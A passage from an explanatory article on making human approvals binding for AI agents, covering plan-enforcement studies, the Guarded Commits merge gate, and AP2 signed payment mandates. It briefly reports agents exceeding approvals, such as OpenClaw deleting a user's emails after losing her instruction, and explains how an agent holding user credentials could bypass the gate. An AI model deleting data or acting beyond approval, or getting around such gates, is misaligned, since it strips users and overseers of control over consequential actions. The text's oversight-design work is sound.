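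These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the program agreed with two human annotators at only 0.31 and 0.34. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.35, so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better. Not every departure from a plan is a mistake. An agent that doesn't find a mug in the cupboard should look elsewhere, but a user who approved a search of the cupboard may not have approved a search of her handbag.

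Oota and colleagues also built software that controls the order of the steps itself instead of leaving it to the model. They report that this raised one model's success on household tasks from 48% to 92%. Only part of that gain can come from holding the agent to its plan, because the 92% belongs to a method that tries several plans and keeps the best result. That works in a simulation, but not if each attempt sends an email. When the software made the models follow one fixed plan, which is closest to what a user approves, the results were less impressive:

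| Model | Plan as text in the prompt | One fixed plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15% | 52% |

Enforcement didn't reduce success on these tasks. The main benefit of enforcing an approved plan is that the user knows which steps will run. If the plan stops fitting the situation, the workflow can ask the user to approve a change, as Magentic-UI does.

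### A gate that checks the approval

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make approvals binding. In its main example, a coding agent proposes changes to a project's source code, tests and deployment settings. A reviewer reads the changed lines and test results and approves. The consequential step is the merge, which adds the changes to the project's protected main version.

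Before people used agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, typically also held the login that authorised it. Now the agent may hold that login while the reviewer clicks "approve" in another program. A log entry of the reviewer's approval doesn't show which version they read, and the agent can merge without checking the log.

In Guarded Commits, a small program holds the only credential for the merge, such as a password or an access token. This program is the gate. The agent can ask it to merge but can't merge by itself. The gate looks up the reviewer's decision in a ledger where software can add entries but not change old ones. It merges only if four conditions hold:

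1. The workflow went through the right approval. Suppose any developer may approve a change to the documentation, but only a senior engineer may approve new deployment settings. If the agent changes both, a junior developer's approval isn't enough. The workflow software, never the model, reports which steps the run went through.
2. The rules match. The reviewer must have decided under the version of the team's rules, and the state of the ledger, that the software fixed when the transaction started.
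3. The content matches. The ledger stores a hash of the approved change, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the content. The gate calculates it again just before the merge.
4. Any shortcut is valid. The software may reuse an earlier decision if the case is equivalent, the rules are the same and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. It may also apply an automatic rule whose checks all pass. Either way, it has to write a new entry for the current case.

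Suppose the agent corrects a comment in the code after the reviewer has approved it. The hash no longer matches, so the approval lapses and the gate blocks the merge. This is a nuisance if the agent only fixed a typo, but the same rule blocks the merge if the agent removed a password check. If the reviewer edits the change herself, the ledger stores hashes of the original, her edit and the result, and the gate merges only the result.

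The first three conditions achieve nothing if the agent has a copy of the credential. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own logins, so an agent could bypass the gate. A designer can prevent this by giving the gate a short-lived token that works for one merge, by blocking the agent's network access to the merge service, or by running the agent in a sandbox without the credential. Guarded Commits assumes one of these measures works but doesn't provide it.

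A gate like this would have protected Yue's inbox. If OpenClaw had been able to read emails but only the gate could delete them, the gate would have refused OpenClaw's deletion requests even after it lost her instruction. Cursor's bug needs a slightly different remedy, because the design covers only irreversible actions and edits to local files are usually reversible. The editor could give the agent read-only access until the user accepts the plan.

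The gate also has to handle failed connections. If the merge service doesn't respond, the gate retries the request with a key derived from the approval, which prevents a duplicate merge if the service supports such keys. The café's supplier would need a similar system to avoid processing the same order twice.

### Evidence from old decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Guarded Commits by replaying 271,035 decisions from public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. For every record that contained the finished text or code, the software reproduced the fingerprint of that content. In a separate test on 999 artificial workflow plans, it accepted all the sound ones and rejected all those with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval. These tests show that the records and checks work as designed, but not whether an agent could get around the gate. Nobody has yet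 compared Guarded Commits with an approval system in actual use.

The replay also measured how many reviews the software could skip by reusing decisions and applying automatic rules:

| Type of decision | Decisions | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | about 42% |
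| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

Most of the skipped code reviews were for changes that affected only documentation. The translation rule was much less successful. It skipped short, low-risk passages that passed checks on terminology and structure, but people had decided differently on about 63% of them. In some cases, they had smoothed awkward phrases or moved words, which the checks didn't cover. Translators also polish acceptable text, so a different decision doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But a rule that skips reviews is hard to defend if people would usually have changed the text it publishes. The ledger makes such a rule easy to find because it records which rule skipped each review.

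The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the replay couldn't test that part of the fourth condition on real data. None of the four conditions requires the reviewer to read the change, so if she approves a dangerous merge without looking, the gate will let that exact merge through.

### Signed mandates for payments

For payments, the shop and the payment provider can also check the approval. This is the idea behind the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent needs two mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how they are paying. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes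 the mandates as a durable record of consent.

If the café owner is present, an order for cups works like this:

1. The agent assembles the order, and Harlow's software returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. A trusted screen shows her the checkout. Ordinary code must run this screen, not a language model.
3. She approves, and the software creates signed mandates that contain a hash of that checkout.
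4. The payment provider checks the Payment Mandate before it releases a means of payment.
5. Harlow checks that the hash matches the checkout it sent, and then completes the sale.

If the agent changes 14 cases to 41 after step 3, the hash doesn't match and Harlow must reject the order. The details also come from the shop instead of the agent. A checkout signed by the shop would have prevented Operator's mistake about the price of the eggs if it had included the fees.

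The owner can also sign an open mandate in advance and leave the agent to shop alone. The mandate might allow up to 14 cases of paper cups from Harlow for at most $400. It names the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use the mandate. It should expire as soon as practical. The agent signs the final order itself, and ordinary code checks the order against each of the owner's limits. The agent may present the mandate again only after receiving a rejection, so that one permission can't be used for several purchases.

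With an open mandate, the owner approves a set of rules, as VeriPlan's users do, and a missing rule causes the same problem. An order for 41 cases fails, but an order for 14 cases of the wrong size passes if she didn't specify the size. The protocol also protects her only where the shop and the payment provider require mandates. An agent with access to a saved card at another shop can still buy without a mandate, just as an agent with its own login can merge code without the gate.

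AP2 also keeps the mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes. If the agent ordered 41 cases when the owner had approved 14, she can use them to prove the error, but if she approved 41 on the trusted screen without reading the number, Harlow can use them to prove that she approved it.
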